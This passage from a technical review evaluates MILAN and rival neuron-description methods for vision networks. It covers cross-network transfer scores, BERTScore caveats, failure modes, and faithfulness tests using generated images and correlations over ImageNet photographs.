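There are three reasons to be cautious about SoftWPMI's lead over WPMI. Oikarinen and Weng chose the WPMI settings (a = 2, λ = 0.6 and 28 images) that worked best on the output neurons of a ResNet50, the same kind of neurons as in the test. SoftWPMI had different settings (a = 10, λ = 1 and 100 images), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of graded membership. The lead also nearly disappears when the methods choose from 20,000 common English words instead of the class names. The average similarity in meaning between the chosen word and the class name is then 0.453 for SoftWPMI and 0.448 for WPMI, and WPMI is slightly ahead on the ImageNet images.

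SoftWPMI works with the full weight of 1, whereas MILAN needs a much lower one. A likely reason is that CLIP-Dissect chooses from a list of real words, so a high weight can't produce a garbled phrase. Oikarinen and Weng also tried two-word labels, but to save time they combined only the 100 best single words for each neuron. This has the same drawback as MILAN's beam search, because a good pair is lost if one of its words scores badly alone.

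The score also helps show whether to trust a label. Two evaluators judged whether CLIP-Dissect's labels fitted the top ten images for each of 500 hidden neurons, giving 1 for yes, 0.5 for maybe and 0 for no. The average rating was 0.66 overall, 0.75 for neurons with a SoftWPMI above 0.16, and 0.53 for the rest. Oikarinen and Weng chose the cutoff using these same ratings, so the gap might be smaller for other neurons.

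### Weighted PMI as a test of labels

Oikarinen and Weng later examined the score more critically. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, which they wrote with Ge Yan, they tested whether WPMI and 17 other measures can detect labels that are too narrow or too broad. This version of WPMI uses labels for individual images:

Σₓ [log c(x) − λ log c̄],

where the sum runs over the images that activate the neuron strongly, c(x) is the probability that the concept is present in image x, and c̄ is its average over all images.

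They imitated a label that is too narrow by removing the concept from a random half of the images that had it, and one that is too broad by adding the concept to random other images until twice as many had it. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. WPMI fell for 95.9% of real neurons when the label became too narrow, but for only 58.8% when it became too broad.

The formula treats labels that are too narrow differently from labels that are too broad. When a label is too narrow, some of the strongly activating images lack the concept, and log c(x) falls sharply for them. When it is too broad, the strongly activating images still have the concept, and only the average c̄ rises. Doubling c̄ lowers the score by λ log 2 per image, so the penalty is small if λ is small and zero if λ is 0. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* rates WPMI as borderline because it passes with some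 settings and fails with others.

In a second test, on neurons whose function was known, the researchers checked how consistently each measure scored correct labels above incorrect ones. A perfect measure would get 1. WPMI averaged 0.80, while the ordinary correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the concept averaged 0.88. Recall, which considers only whether the strongly activating images have the concept, averaged 0.67.

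Cosine similarity came second with 0.87, although it was by far the worst method in CLIP-Dissect. The kind of concept score probably matters because cosine similarity doesn't subtract the average as correlation does. Labels are close to 0 for most images, whereas CLIP's raw scores for a word may vary little between images.

MILAN computes its two probabilities differently, so these percentages don't apply to it directly, but its choice of description depends on λ in the same way. If the captioner gives a broad and a narrow description equal probability, their scores differ only because of the prior. At λ = 0.2, a description that is twice as common scores only 0.14 points lower.

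## Transfer to other networks, datasets and tasks

People have already described the neurons in the seven seed networks, so MILAN is useful only if it also works on neurons that nobody has described. Hernandez and colleagues checked this by cross-validation. They trained MILAN on one part of MILANNOTATIONS, generated descriptions for neurons in another part, and compared these with the human captions using BERTScore. They describe the results as a sanity check on the two learned models rather than direct evidence that MILAN is reliable or useful for interpretability.

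### The splits and their scores

In the simplest test, Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN on 90% of a network's neurons and tested it on the other 10%. In the harder tests, they held out every network with a certain architecture, training dataset or task (classifying or generating images).

The training neuron counts in the table follow from the sizes of the seed networks. They include the 10% of the data that Hernandez and colleagues held out to decide when to stop training.

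| Trained on | Tested on | Training neurons | Test neurons | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | same network | 1,037 | 115 | .39 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | same network | 1,239 | 137 | .47 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | same network | 3,514 | 390 | .35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | same network | 3,514 | 390 | .28 |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | same network | 3,370 | 374 | .49 |
| BigGAN, Places365 | same network | 4,493 | 499 | .52 |
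| both AlexNets | both ResNet152s | 2,528 | 7,808 | .28 |
| both ResNet152s | both AlexNets | 7,808 | 2,528 | .35 |
| all convolutional networks | DINO | 19,072 | 1,200 | .34 |
| ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 8,800 or 10,000 | 10,272 | .30 |
| Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 10,272 | 8,800 | .33 |
| classifiers | both BigGANs | 10,336 | 8,736 | .34 |
| both BigGANs | classifiers | 8,736 | 10,336 | .27 |

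The number of neurons used for training on ImageNet networks is uncertain because Hernandez and colleagues may have left out DINO. They must have left it out of the ImageNet test set, because that set has 8,800 neurons, exactly the number in the three convolutional ImageNet networks.

Hernandez and colleagues conclude that new neurons in a familiar generator are the easiest to describe, and that transfer from generators to classifiers is the hardest. They also say that MILAN labels transformer neurons correctly as often as convolutional ones, such as those in AlexNet. The scores are almost the same (.34 and .35), which is encouraging because the training data for the DINO test contained no transformer. But BERTScore doesn't measure how often labels are correct. An average of .34 could come from many mediocre descriptions or from a mix of very good and very bad ones. The DINO test also had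 by far the largest training set.

### How much is lost in transfer

The raw scores depend on how well MILAN transfers and on how easy the test neurons are to describe. Comparing each transfer score with the score for the same kind of neurons when MILAN was trained on their own network roughly separates the two. The averages in the second column below come from the first six rows of the table above, weighted by the number of test neurons.

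| Test neurons | Trained on the same network | Trained on other networks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | .43 | .35 | .08 |
| ResNet152 | .32 | .28 | .04 |
| ImageNet networks | .41 | .33 | .08 |
| Places365 networks | .42 | .30 | .12 |
| BigGAN | .51 | .34 | .17 |
| Classifiers | .34 | .27 | .07 |

By this measure, the hardest transfer is from classifiers to generators, with a drop of .17, compared with .07 in the opposite direction. The raw score is higher for generators only because their neurons are so easy to describe after training on the same network. The human captions for BigGAN are repetitive, so a test neuron probably resembles many of the training neurons, and MILAN loses this advantage when it trains on classifiers.

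Small differences in these tables don't mean much. Some of the same-network scores are based on little more than 100 neurons, and Hernandez and colleagues report no error bars. The baseline that Fauzulhaq and colleagues retrained also shows how much a score can change with the split and settings. The small loss for ResNet152 may also be misleading, because the published captioner seems to have trained badly on one of the two ResNets.

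The splits also differ in more than the property they are meant to test. Hernandez and colleagues trained on three times as many neurons for the transfer from ResNet152 to AlexNet as for the reverse, which could explain part of the gap between .35 and .28. The two BigGAN tests had training sets of similar size, but they changed both the architecture and the task. To isolate the effect of one property, one would have to train on equal numbers of neurons and change only that property.

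The experiment that tested the prior held out one classifier at a time, which is closer to how someone would use MILAN in practice. The other six seed networks supplied at least 16,368 training neurons. Results were clearly worse than in the same-network test only for the AlexNet trained on Places365 (.37 compared with .47). For the other three classifiers, training on many captions from other networks worked about as well as training on fewer captions from the same network.

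MILAN's transfer results are encouraging for new networks that resemble the seed networks. When Hernandez and colleagues held out the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the training data still included another AlexNet and three other networks trained on ImageNet. None of their tests combines a new architecture with a new dataset.

### Familiar images and a familiar encoder

Even a held-out network may not be entirely new to MILAN. The two concerns below are inferences from how the tests were designed, and Hernandez and colleagues don't measure either effect.

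A held-out network may share probing images with the training networks. A ResNet152 has 3,904 annotated neurons with 15 exemplars each, or 58,560 exemplar slots. If the researchers ran the same 50,000 photographs through every ImageNet classifier, many exemplars of a held-out AlexNet would already have appeared in training, along with human captions. The captioner could then rely partly on memorized images. This would help only to a point, because two neurons can fire on different parts of the same photograph.

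The tests across datasets should largely avoid this problem, assuming that each network was probed with images from its own training dataset. Their scores of .30 and .33 are in the same range as the .28 and .35 for transfer between architectures. This suggests that shared images don't raise the scores by much, though the tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

Second, MILAN's encoder is a ResNet101 trained on ImageNet. When Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN on Places365 networks and tested it on ImageNet networks, the captions were new to the decoder, but the encoder had already learned to distinguish the ImageNet classes. This might be why MILAN did slightly better in this direction than in the reverse. The effect is probably small, since *DeViL* obtained nearly the same average score with a CLIP encoder as with a ResNet101.

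### Comparison with the earlier methods

Hernandez and colleagues also ran Network Dissection and Compositional Explanations on the four held-out classifiers. The last column repeats the agreement between human annotators for comparison.

| Held-out network | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | MILAN | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .01 | .24 | .38 | .25 |
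| AlexNet, Places365 | .02 | .21 | .37 | .27 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | .01 | .25 | .35 | .21 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | .03 | .22 | .31 | .17 |

MILAN leads Network Dissection by .09 to .16. Part of the lead comes from its larger vocabulary. For example, it described one neuron as responding to splashes of water, and neither of the older methods has a clearly equivalent concept. MILAN also has an advantage in this test because it learned from captions by the same pool of workers who wrote the reference captions. It could pick up their habits, such as writing "red objects" where Network Dissection would name a colour. This similarity in style raises the BERTScore whether or not the description is more accurate.

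The very low scores for Compositional Explanations are more surprising, since the method was designed to improve on Network Dissection. Hernandez and colleagues give two reasons. Their version of Network Dissection takes labels from several segmentation models, which together recognise many more concepts than the fixed dataset used by Compositional Explanations. Compositional Explanations also tends to produce complex formulas, which lowers its precision.

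BERTScore's treatment of formulas probably matters too. Suppose a neuron fires on water but not on swimming pools, and the label is "water AND NOT swimming pool". A person would write "water". BERTScore matches every word in the label with the human caption, so it penalises "swimming pool" as extra content even though the formula excludes it. It also penalises "AND" and "NOT", which captions rarely use this way. A score near zero therefore doesn't mean that the formulas are no better than random labels. Mu and Andreas used a different standard, showing that longer formulas better matched the neurons' activation masks.

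The settings may have put both older methods at a disadvantage. For Compositional Explanations, Hernandez and colleagues took the exemplars from ADE20k, a dataset of segmented scenes, so the formulas may describe different pictures from those the annotators saw. They also limited the formulas to three concepts. For Network Dissection, they used the same exemplar settings as for MILAN but removed textures from the vocabulary, which could have lowered its performance in early layers. MILAN clearly did better than these versions of the two methods, but the size of the gap depends partly on these settings.

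MILAN is faster than Network Dissection and Compositional Explanations. Oikarinen and Weng timed the methods on five layers of a ResNet50, using one Tesla P100 graphics processor. MILAN took 55 and a half minutes, Network Dissection more than four hours and Compositional Explanations well over 14 hours. Oikarinen and Weng's own method, CLIP-Dissect, took just under four minutes.

### Why MILAN agrees with people more than they agree with each other

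MILAN scores higher than the human annotators on all four networks in the table. It may describe neurons better than a person does, but there are at least two other explanations for the higher scores.

The scores for MILAN and for the human annotators may have been calculated differently. Every neuron has three human captions, and Hernandez and colleagues don't say how they combined them when they scored MILAN. According to release notes reproduced by PyUp, the bert-score software library returns the score for the closest reference text when there are several. A description that scored .10, .20 and .45 against the three captions would average .25, about the same as typical human agreement, but its best match would be .45. If Hernandez and colleagues used the library's rule for MILAN but averaged over pairs of captions for the annotators, MILAN had an easier task.

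The other explanation is that MILAN tends to write typical captions. Two annotators' captions differ partly because each has its own peculiarities, and a typical caption has fewer of these. Similarly, if several measurements scatter around a centre with variance s², the average squared distance between two of them is 2s², but the average squared distance from one to the centre is only s². A typical description can therefore agree with each annotator better than the annotators agree with each other, even if it contains no additional information about the neuron.

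Network Dissection was not trained on the captions, so it can't have learned what a typical caption looks like. Its labels still agree with human captions about as well as those captions agree with each other, and slightly better on both ResNets. This favours the first explanation, but not decisively, since short, general labels may simply score well on this dataset, as "depictions" did when Bai and colleagues tested it.

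Both effects could contribute. Either way, the comparison with human agreement doesn't show how accurate MILAN is. A fairer comparison would set aside one human caption for each neuron and score both that caption and MILAN's description against the other two.

### Short descriptions with few nouns

Besides being shorter and less varied than human captions, MILAN's descriptions of held-out neurons contain twice the share of adjectives, 19.8% compared with 9.4%.

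The share of adjectives makes MILAN's descriptions look more detailed than they are. MILAN's descriptions average 2.7 words and people's average 4.5, so multiplying by the shares gives about 0.5 adjectives per description for MILAN and 0.4 for people. The number of nouns differs more, at 1.4 per description for MILAN and 2.2 for people. MILAN mostly leaves out second and third nouns and the words that connect them.

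In some of the randomly chosen examples in the MILAN paper, MILAN left out part of what a person had described. It wrote "food" where a person wrote "fruit, insects, food", and "grass" where a person wrote "green animals and plants". These descriptions may fit many of the images, but a reader wouldn't learn from them that the first neuron also responds to insects or the second to animals. MILAN is sometimes more specific than the person, as when it wrote "dog noses" for a neuron that a person had described as "noses".

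When MILAN describes neurons unlike those it trained on, it often uses more adjectives than people do. After training on classifiers, it described BigGAN neurons using 25.3% adjectives, compared with about 8% in people's descriptions of the same neurons. These descriptions were also the shortest of any test, averaging 2.1 words. After training on Places365 networks, MILAN used 26.9% adjectives for ImageNet networks, compared with about 11% for people. The human figures are averages over layers, weighted by the number of neurons. A likely reason for the difference is that colours and simple patterns look much the same in any network, so the captioner can still recognise them when it doesn't recognise the objects. The difference was small for transfer from BigGAN to classifiers, where MILAN used 14.2% adjectives and people about 11%.

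More varied descriptions don't necessarily get a higher BERTScore. In the same-network tests on the two ResNets, MILAN described 390 neurons in each. For the network trained on ImageNet, it used 121 distinct words, averaged 2.8 words per description and scored .35. For the one trained on Places365, it used 376 distinct words, averaged 4.3 words per description and scored .28. The longer descriptions may have been worse, but human captions for the Places365 network are also longer and agree less with one another, so any specific description is less likely to match them. Choosing between versions of MILAN by BERTScore alone could favor the one that writes the plainest descriptions, even though Hernandez and colleagues wanted specific ones.

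### How the descriptions fail

Hernandez and colleagues illustrate three kinds of failure:

| Neuron | Human caption | MILAN's description | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fifth layer | "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects" | "noodle dishes" | wrong object |
| BigGAN | "sea life" | "similar color patterns" | too vague |
| DINO | "the crowd" | "athletes" | describes the surroundings |

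The exemplars of the AlexNet neuron include brass instruments, which MILAN described as noodles. The mistake is understandable, since both can be yellow, shiny and curved. In a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, MILAN called all brass instruments flutes. This is a much smaller error, since flutes are also wind instruments, but someone searching the descriptions for trumpet neurons would miss the neuron.

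The "sea life" neuron is an example of how MILAN handles concepts missing from its training data. Its description, "similar color patterns", may be true, since sea creatures may well have similar colours, but it leaves out what a person would consider most important. A vague description is less dangerous than a wrong one in one respect, because readers can tell from the text alone that it is uninformative. The wrong description "noodle dishes" sounds as precise as a correct one, and readers can only spot the mistake by looking at the images.

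In the third case, the neuron fired on spectators, but MILAN described the people they were watching. Errors like this are the drawback of giving the encoder access to the image outside the mask, because the captioner has to learn from examples when the surroundings matter.

In a fourth kind of failure, the description covers only part of what a neuron responds to, as when the description of the "dog faces and cupcakes" neuron left out the cupcakes. This may be the hardest failure to notice, because a reader who checks a few exemplars might see only dogs.

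Hernandez and colleagues don't report how often each failure occurs. BERTScore can't measure this, because it gives a low score both to a wrong description and to a correct one that uses different words.

### Versions trained on a single dataset

Oikarinen and Weng compared three versions of MILAN, trained on captions for ImageNet networks, Places365 networks or both. They judged the descriptions by eye alongside each neuron's five most activating images.

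The version of MILAN trained only on Places365 captions had trouble with concepts such as spiders when it described a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. MILAN's encoder had almost certainly been trained on images of spiders, because ImageNet has several classes of them. But people rarely mention spiders when they describe neurons in networks trained on scenes, so the decoder had little or no chance to learn the word. More varied captions might solve this problem, but a better encoder wouldn't.

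The version trained only on ImageNet captions did better in the other direction, on a ResNet18 trained on Places365. Oikarinen and Weng found it similar to the version trained on both datasets, though it missed more neurons or described them too generally, such as by calling a bus neuron "vehicles".

In early layers, the choice of training captions seems to matter less. For one neuron in the first residual layer of the ResNet50, the version trained on both datasets produced "horizontal stripes" and the Places365 version produced "stripes". For another, the descriptions were "purple and red objects" and "pink and purple objects". Early neurons respond to colours and patterns that occur in all kinds of photographs, so most of the loss in transfer may come from deeper layers. There are exceptions, such as an early ResNet152 neuron that responds to text, which the Places365 version did not identify.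 Scores for individual layers would show where the loss occurs, but Hernandez and colleagues give only averages for whole test sets.

These observations come from a few examples, and the selection didn't favour MILAN. In the comparisons that include spiders and buses, Oikarinen and Weng showed the neurons for which either Network Dissection or their own method had its highest scores. MILAN's errors on these neurons show that it can fail on neurons with a clear meaning, but they don't show how often it fails on randomly chosen neurons.

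### Images unlike the training data

Bai and colleagues call MILAN brittle, writing that it often performs poorly outside its training data, and attribute this to the small number of captions it learned from. The explanation is plausible, but their main comparison used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and a ResNet18 trained on Places365. Both are close relatives of the seed networks, so poor results there would suggest that MILAN performs poorly in general, not that it gets worse with distance from its training data.

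Hernandez and colleagues' cross-validation also can't show how MILAN would describe neurons in a network that analyzes X-rays or classifies crops in satellite images. All seven seed networks were trained on ImageNet or Places365, so even the hardest split involves everyday objects and scenes.

MILAN may well do badly on medical images, because its encoder learned to recognise objects in photographs and its decoder can use only the words that crowd workers used to describe pictures of such objects. If a neuron responded to a particular kind of lung damage, MILAN might describe it as "white areas", which could be accurate but would be little use to a radiologist. It might also name a familiar object with a similar shape, as it did with the noodles.

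Oikarinen and Weng warn that CLIP-Dissect, which relies on the general model CLIP, may not work without changes on tasks that need very specialised knowledge, such as classifying astronomical images. They suggest replacing CLIP with a similar model trained for the field. Adapting MILAN would require new captions. For medical images, the annotators would probably have to be specialists, who cost far more than the eight cents per caption that Hernandez and colleagues paid.

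## Whether the descriptions match what the neurons do

One neuron in the first layer of a ResNet152 fires on underwater scenes, and both the people who captioned it and CLIP-Dissect described it that way. Oikarinen and Weng think the neuron probably responds to the colour blue. If they are right, MILAN could describe it as "underwater scenes", match the human captions perfectly and still be wrong. Nearly all underwater photographs are blue, so nobody can tell which explanation is right from the neuron's top images alone.

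BERTScore measures how well a description agrees with captions. Faithfulness is how well the description predicts what the neuron responds to, including in images that weren't used to write it. A description can be unfaithful because some images fit it but don't activate the neuron, or because the neuron responds to images that don't fit it. For example, "underwater scenes" would have only the second fault if the neuron responded to underwater photographs but also to blue cars.

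Two research groups have run the main comparisons that include MILAN, and both have developed rival methods. Their tests differ a lot in how much they reveal about faithfulness.

### Neurons with a known function

The correct description of a classifier's output neuron is the name of its class. Oikarinen and Weng used the output neurons of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet to choose between scoring methods, as described earlier, and also to compare CLIP-Dissect with MILAN and Network Dissection. They turned the label each method gave a neuron and the neuron's class name into vectors and computed the cosine between them, once using a general sentence encoder called mpnet and once using the text half of CLIP. Bai and colleagues later ran the same test on Describe-and-Dissect.

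| Method | Similarity, mpnet | Similarity, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | .279 | .708 |
| Network Dissection | .295 | .693 |
| CLIP-Dissect, choosing from Broden's labels | .420 | .739 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | .459 | .760 |
| CLIP-Dissect, choosing from 20,000 common words | .526 | .790 |

MILAN and Network Dissection have similar scores, and which one scores higher depends on the encoder. CLIP-Dissect scores well above both. Its larger vocabulary explains only part of the lead, because it still scores .420 when restricted to Broden's labels. The results for MILAN are the same to four decimal places in both papers. Oikarinen and Weng also co-wrote the second paper, so both probably report the same measurement.

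This test puts MILAN at a disadvantage because it learned from captions of hidden neurons, few of which name a species or a breed. Someone who sees fifteen photographs of schnauzers will probably write "dogs", which is true but quite far from "standard schnauzer", so even a perfect imitation of human captions would lose points. Output neurons also have no activation map, so MILAN can't use a mask to find the relevant part of the image.

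Describe-and-Dissect weakens this defence. It also writes free text without seeing the class names, yet it scores .459. The general models it uses have probably seen many more names of animals and objects than MILAN's captioner has. This suggests that the problem is MILAN's small set of training captions rather than free text itself. In this test, MILAN's BERTScore is .821 and Describe-and-Dissect's is .829, but these scores are probably unrescaled, unlike those in MILAN's own tests.

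Oikarinen and Weng also tested hidden neurons, by trying to work out what an image shows from the description of a single neuron:

1. Run an image through the ResNet50 and note which class the network predicts.
2. In the last hidden layer, find the neuron that contributes most to that prediction. Its contribution is its activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to the class.
3. Take the description of that neuron and find the most similar class name.
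4. Check whether this is the class of the image.

This gave the right class for 2.3% of images with MILAN's descriptions, 3.4% with Network Dissection's and 10.3% with CLIP-Dissect's. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, so MILAN's descriptions carry some information about the class, but much less than CLIP-Dissect's.

An accurate description can still lead to the wrong class name, so the low percentages don't mean that 98% of MILAN's descriptions are wrong. As Oikarinen and Weng point out, the neuron that contributes most to a class often responds to something other than the class itself. A neuron for wheels might contribute most to "sports car", for example, and describing it correctly could lead the procedure to choose a different class. General descriptions do especially badly. ImageNet has 118 dog breeds, and if a method described every dog neuron as "dogs", the procedure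 would choose the same class name each time. It would then be right for fewer than 1% of dog photographs, even though the descriptions might all be true.

Both tests therefore reward specificity as well as accuracy. This is a reasonable standard for MILAN, whose descriptions are meant to be specific.

### Ratings of the top images

Bai and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare descriptions. The study used 200 randomly chosen neurons from each of four layers of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and 50 from each of four layers of a ResNet18 trained on Places365. For each neuron, three workers saw its ten most activating images and four descriptions, rated each description from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and picked the best.

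| Method | Rating, ResNet50 | Chosen as best | Rating, ResNet18 | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

MILAN's average is just above the middle of the scale, and crowd workers can be generous. In a similar study by Oikarinen and Weng, which also used ten images and a five-point scale, descriptions picked at random from the word list averaged 2.61. CLIP-Dissect averaged 3.57 there, close to its ratings in the table, so the two scales seem comparable. If they are, MILAN scores about 0.5 to 0.6 points above random descriptions, and CLIP-Dissect scores roughly one point above them.

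Workers chose MILAN's description as best only 13% of the time, but they could pick only one per neuron, so they passed over a good description whenever another was more detailed. The ratings are better evidence of how well MILAN's descriptions fit.

The choice of images may have put MILAN at a disadvantage. Bai and colleagues showed workers the top images found by their own method, which ranks images by the neuron's average activation over the whole image and adds cropped versions to the collection. They argue that their collection includes the images that the other methods use and covers the most concepts, but the workers may still have judged MILAN's descriptions against images that MILAN was not given. MILAN's descriptions can change a lot with its input. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the probing images changed about 29% of its descriptions in one late layer.

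A larger problem is that the study can't detect the mistake in the underwater example. If all ten images show underwater scenes, workers should strongly agree with "underwater scenes", whatever the neuron responds to. The study measures how well descriptions fit the images that activate a neuron most strongly, which is useful but only part of faithfulness.

### Making pictures from a description

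*CoSy* takes the opposite approach. It starts from the description and checks whether images that fit it activate the neuron. The test has three steps:

1. Give the description to an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, and make 50 pictures. For networks trained on objects, the prompt asks for a realistic close-up photograph of whatever the description names.
2. Run these pictures through the network, along with a control set of ordinary photographs from the validation images of the network's own dataset. Record the neuron's average activation over each picture.
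3. Compare the two groups of activations.

There are two scores for the comparison. The area under the curve (AUC) is the share of pairs, each made up of one control photograph and one generated picture, in which the generated picture activates the neuron more. An AUC of 1 means that every generated picture beats every control photograph, and 0.5 is what one would expect if the description had nothing to do with the neuron. The mean activation difference (MAD) is

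(mean for generated pictures − mean for control photographs) / standard deviation for control photographs.

Suppose the control photographs produce activations of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and two generated pictures produce 4 and 7. The 4 exceeds three of the controls and the 7 exceeds all four, so the AUC is 7/8 = 0.875. The generated pictures average 5.5, and the controls average 3 with a standard deviation of 2.16, so the MAD is (5.5 − 3)/2.16 = 1.16. If the 7 were a 70, the AUC would stay the same but the MAD would rise to 15.7. The AUC measures how reliably the description picks out activating images, while the MAD also reflects how strongly those images activate the neuron.

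*CoSy* first tried the test on output neurons. For 50 neurons in each of four ImageNet classifiers, the correct class name had an average AUC of .98 or .99, while a randomly chosen class name averaged between .44 and .49. The generator's pictures therefore work well enough for the test when the description names an object.

The team then compared MILAN with CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on 50 random neurons from the second-to-last layer of six networks. INVERT labels a neuron with the class, or combination of classes, that the neuron best separates from other images.

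| Network | AUC, MILAN | AUC, CLIP-Dissect | AUC, INVERT | MAD, MILAN | MAD, CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | .61 | .93 | .93 | 0.69 | 3.85 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | .44 | .95 | .96 | −0.08 | 4.98 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | .53 | .78 | .89 | 0.12 | 1.29 |
| DINO, ImageNet | .59 | .95 | .73 | 0.37 | 4.59 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | .56 | .82 | .85 | 0.44 | 2.52 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | .65 | .92 | .94 | 1.11 | 3.73 |

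ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer and DenseNet161 is a convolutional classifier. MILAN comes last on every network. The reported spread between neurons implies a standard error of about .03 to .04 for MILAN's averages, so they are clearly above chance (.5) for the ResNet18, DINO and the ResNet50 trained on Places365. On the other three networks, the difference from chance could be luck. The spread is also wide enough that some descriptions must do well and others must do worse than a random description.

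Distance from MILAN's training data doesn't explain these results. The ResNet50 trained on ImageNet has the lowest score, even though it is closely related to one of the seed networks, the ResNet152 trained on the same images.

A more serious objection is that some accurate descriptions are hard to test with generated pictures. *CoSy* reports that MILAN often produced abstract phrases such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", and acknowledges that the generator's difficulty in drawing these probably contributed a lot to MILAN's low scores. "Edges of objects" would be even harder to test, because the generator has to draw particular objects, and their edges may look nothing like the ones the neuron responds to. The control photographs also contain edges of objects, so the phrase gives no reason to expect a stronger response to the generated pictures. MILAN writes such phrases about the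 region inside a mask, but the test uses them as descriptions of whole pictures.

The team answers that people should be able to understand an explanation, so a phrase that is hard to draw may also be a poor description. This is convincing for "similar patterns" and "nothing", both of which MILAN produced, but less so for "edges of objects", which makes sense to anyone who can see the masks. However, all the neurons in the table come from layers near the output, where neurons mostly respond to objects and scenes, so abstract phrases should be less common there if MILAN is working well.

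General descriptions also get low scores even when the generator draws them perfectly. Suppose a neuron responds only to dogs, which make up about 12% of ImageNet photographs, and MILAN describes it as "animals". If a quarter of the generated pictures show dogs, those pictures should beat all the control photographs without dogs and about half of those with dogs, which is 94% of the total. The other three quarters should beat only about half of the photographs without dogs, or 44% of the total. The AUC is then

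0.25 × 0.94 + 0.75 × 0.44 = 0.565,

compared with 0.94 for "dogs". MILAN's scores could therefore come partly from descriptions that are true but vague. A reader who wants to know what the neuron does would still learn little from them.

The comparison also favours the other two methods. INVERT chooses labels by AUC, the same kind of score the test uses, and shares three authors with *CoSy*. The names of the dataset's classes, which suit these networks especially well, were added to CLIP-Dissect's word list. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) repeated the test without the added names. On the four networks in both studies, the AUC was .03 to .08 lower than in *CoSy* for CLIP-Dissect and .08 to .10 lower for INVERT. The two studies tested different random neurons, so these differences are approximate. MILAN scored at least .25 below CLIP-Dissect on every network, so the added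 names can explain only a small part of the gap.

In the earlier layers of a ResNet18, all the methods scored lower, and MILAN's AUC stayed close to 0.5. Neurons there respond to simple patterns, and *CoSy* reports that the methods tended to give them overly complex labels. The image generator is also least reliable for descriptions of simple patterns, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from bad descriptions and how much from bad images.

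### Responses across a whole collection of images

The underwater description would do well on this test because the generated pictures would all be blue, so they would activate the neuron strongly. The test can't reveal that the neuron also responds to blue cars, because it uses only pictures meant to fit the description and a control set that nobody has checked against the description.

To find that out, one has to know which of the ordinary photographs fit the description. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used the Pearson correlation for this. For each image x in a collection, let a(x) be the neuron's activation and c(x) the probability that the image fits the description. The correlation is the average over all images of

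[(a(x) − mean of a) / (standard deviation of a)] × [(c(x) − mean of c) / (standard deviation of c)].

The correlation is 1 if the two always rise and fall together in proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. It falls if the neuron ignores images that fit the description or responds to images that don't.

With invented numbers, suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs are mainly blue, that 20 of those 100 show underwater scenes, and that the neuron fires equally on all the blue ones. The three kinds of test would give these results:

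| Test | "Underwater scenes" | "Blue things" |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the top images, if all are underwater | every image fits | every image fits |
| AUC with generated pictures | .95 | .95 |
| Correlation over all 1,000 photographs | .43 | 1.00 |

Only the correlation shows that the first description is too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared eight methods in this way, using late layers of a ResNet50 and a ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. They used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate how well each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs matched each description. For five of the methods, they repeated the test with crowd workers as judges.

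The comparison includes MAIA (2024), a language-model agent that can experiment on a neuron. Its authors include Hernandez, Schwettmann and Andreas from the MILAN paper. The comparison also includes Linear Explanations, by Oikarinen and Weng, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × "dog" + 2 × "cat", but here it could use only one concept per neuron.

| Method | ResNet50, SigLIP | ResNet50, people | ViT-B/16, SigLIP | ViT-B/16, people |
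|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | .092 | – | .019 | – |
| Network Dissection | .124 | – | .034 | – |
| MAIA | .140 | .122 | .150 | .094 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | .153 | .158 | .105 | .067 |
| Linear Explanations, from class labels | .179 | – | .270 | – |
| INVERT | .187 | .126 | .134 | .077 |
| CLIP-Dissect | .190 | .150 | .185 | .123 |
| Linear Explanations, from SigLIP | .241 | .178 | .297 | .151 |

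MILAN has the lowest score on both networks. The result for the transformer deserves little weight, because MILAN needs an activation map and these neurons produce a single number. The researchers filled a whole map with that number, which left no region for MILAN to describe, and they say this may partly explain some methods' low scores. The ResNet50 has ordinary activation maps, so this doesn't explain MILAN's low score there.

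All the correlations are low. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in activations that a description accounts for in a linear model. On the ResNet50, this is about 6% for the best method and less than 1% for MILAN. One reason for the low correlations is that many neurons respond to several things, and a single phrase can't cover them all. When Linear Explanations could combine class labels, using an average of 4.4 per neuron, its correlation on the ResNet50 rose from .179 to .292. MILAN can also list several things, as in "birds and poles", but usually writes fewer than three words.

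SigLIP judges whole images, so MILAN's descriptions of regions have the same problem here as with generated pictures. Almost every photograph contains edges of objects, for example, and a description that fits every image can't correlate with what a neuron does. But this test doesn't require generating a picture from the description, and MILAN still comes last.

The human ratings offer a check on SigLIP. Labelling all 50,000 photographs for a single description would cost about $600 with three raters per photograph, and a small random sample would be nearly useless. If one photograph in a thousand shows the concept, 90 random photographs have a 91% chance of containing none at all. Oikarinen and colleagues instead chose photographs with a probability roughly proportional to

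|standardised activation × standardised SigLIP estimate|,

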